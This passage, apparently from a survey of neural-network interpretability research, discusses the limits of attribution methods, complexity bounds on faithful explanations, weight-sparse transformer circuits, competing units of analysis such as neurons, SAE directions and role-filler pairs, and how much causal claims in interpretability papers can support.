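With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a watermark of ten pixels.

The theorem concerns the worst-case network, so the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at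 a time, so they don't measure how well the methods identify whole regions.

For other questions too, the answer to one does not generally determine the answer to another. Two functions can have the same maximising input and differ elsewhere. Adding the same function to every class score changes the saliency maps but no decision. A unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy depends on it. The premise includes the words "in general" because the gradient and the maximising input agree in a linear model. Inferring one answer from another requires a reason that applies to the network being studied, for example that it is nearly linear over the relevant range.

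### How much a short explanation must leave out

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a proof that any explanation simpler than the model must contain some error. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. This makes the result nearly true by definition, because no program shorter than the shortest one can reproduce the model exactly. The result also doesn't compare the size of the explanation with the size of the weights. A network with 50 million weights could compute a function that fits on one line, and that line would describe its behaviour exactly.

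Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, address part of this gap by bringing in the difficulty of the task. Apart from small terms, they prove that

$$\text{loss} + \text{length of explanation} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The loss is the average negative log-probability that the AI gives to the right output. $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output $Y$ from the input $X$. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program could compute the AI's probabilities from it. Someone could then use those probabilities to write a compact code for the right output, and the explanation and code together can't be shorter than the shortest program. If $C(Y \mid X)$ is 10,000 bits and the loss is 2,000, the explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits.

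Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. The inequality supports this only weakly for systems with short outputs. A program can always copy out the answer, so the right side can't be much larger than the length of a typical output. A classifier with 1,000 classes outputs about ten bits, so the inequality sets no useful limit for one photograph at a time. The support is stronger for systems that produce long texts or images.

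Neither proof shows how much an approximate explanation must omit, or whether the omitted part matters to anyone. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that are important for its use.

### Networks trained to be easier to understand

The premise about omission might hold only because ordinary networks are so tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

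They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held everything outside it at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

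A complete diagram of the circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in an early layer is active on an opening mark, whether single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

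Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. This happened even in the full model, and also in similarly capable ordinary models. Predicting a new failure tested the explanation much harder than fitting known examples would have.

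Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

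These models weaken the premise but don't refute it. The quotation-mark explanation accounts almost completely for how the circuit does its task because its range is narrow, and it leaves out what the same parts do elsewhere. The two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's centre have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

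A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But explaining every weight this way would produce a list of perhaps millions of explanations, and a reader with a particular question would still have to pick out the relevant ones.

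Sparse models may also help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with an ordinary model and learned a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

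### Whether there is one right unit

Mueller and colleagues surveyed the kinds of parts that researchers use in causal explanations and found drawbacks to all of them. The argument that no single method explains a whole network would be much weaker if networks had one natural kind of part, because researchers could describe those parts and build every other explanation from them.

| Part | Main advantage | Main drawback |
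|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few, so even slow methods can test them all | Doesn't show how the layer encodes or uses information |
| Neuron | Researchers can test every one | Often has several unrelated meanings |
| Set of neurons | Can capture a concept that several neurons share | A layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible sets |
| Attention head | Shows how information moves between tokens | Usually has several roles |
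| Direction | Often easier to interpret than a neuron | There are infinitely many, so finding one usually requires training something extra |
| Subspace with several dimensions | Can capture relationships such as "greater than" | Finding one takes a specific hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computation |

Some features need more than one direction. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

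Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best choice of unit depends on the goal. Testing whole layers or neurons may be enough to find where in a network something happens. To check a specific idea about how the network solves a task, they suggest looking for a subspace that plays the proposed role. They recommend that researchers without such an idea start with directions found by a method such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They also expect researchers to discover better units than these.

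Hu and colleagues argue that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results, but should treat that level as a hypothesis to test. A researcher who finds a selective unit can check whether the other units still carry the relevant information without it, or, after finding a pattern across many units, whether a few of them are enough to produce the behaviour. An explanation may also be stable at one level but not at another. In some language models, for instance, the algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry it out change.

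These two positions are compatible, because the goal determines what needs explaining and experiments can then show which parts explain it. Neurons are convenient to study, but they may not be the parts that matter.

A proposal from 2026 adds another candidate. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a problem with representing a sentence as a sum of features. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats. Their solution pairs each word, called a filler, with a role such as subject or object. It multiplies every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list, which gives a small table, and then adds the tables. With (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, the nouns in the two sentences become

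$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3\\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To test whether networks represent structure like this, the researchers fitted role and filler vectors to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, a language model, then replaced the activations with the fitted versions and let the model continue running. They tested it on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. With the best choice of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. They could also edit one role-filler pair at a time. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model respond as if the sentence had been about polite economists instead of polite tourists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

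This is strong evidence that role–filler pairs describe something the model uses on these tasks. But the researchers supplied the roles, and the inputs followed fixed patterns. A good fit also doesn't show that the model uses exactly those roles, since a more detailed set of roles can imitate a simpler one. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks perform this multiplication. They conclude only that such pairs are "some units of analysis" that affect behaviour, which doesn't rule out others.

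How precisely researchers need to identify a unit depends on what they will do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single fact requires the individual elements within it. Two SAEs that divide the same subspace differently might therefore work equally well for steering but not for editing a fact.

They also distinguish the kinds of evidence behind a causal claim, using a model that refuses harmful requests as an example:

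| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work on new attempts to get around refusal |
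| On one prompt, different activations would have led to refusal | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, so it may reflect loose wording more often than mistaken findings.

### A trivial reading and a useful one

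On one reading, the conclusion is trivial, and a researcher could accept it without changing how they work. Any short description of a complicated thing leaves something out, whether it is a map of a city or an explanation of a neural network.

The useful reading is that an explanation of one target supports a claim about another only with a further argument or test. For example, a loan applicant can't conclude from a positive attribution for income that earning more would help. Similarly, steering a model towards politeness with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to be polite. Readers should also check that two explanations concern the same target and inputs before treating them as contradictory.

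Even if no single method explains a whole network, methods that address the same question can still be compared, and a researcher can't rescue a failed explanation by changing the question afterwards. Morcos and Leavitt recommend stating a hypothesis in advance, along with the result that would count against it. Suppose a researcher claims that a heat map shows why a network classified an image as a husky rather than a shih-tzu. Covering the highlighted pixels should then reduce the husky score's lead over the shih-tzu score. If both scores fall by the same amount, the map may still explain the husky score, but the researcher's claim about the choice between the two breeds was wrong.
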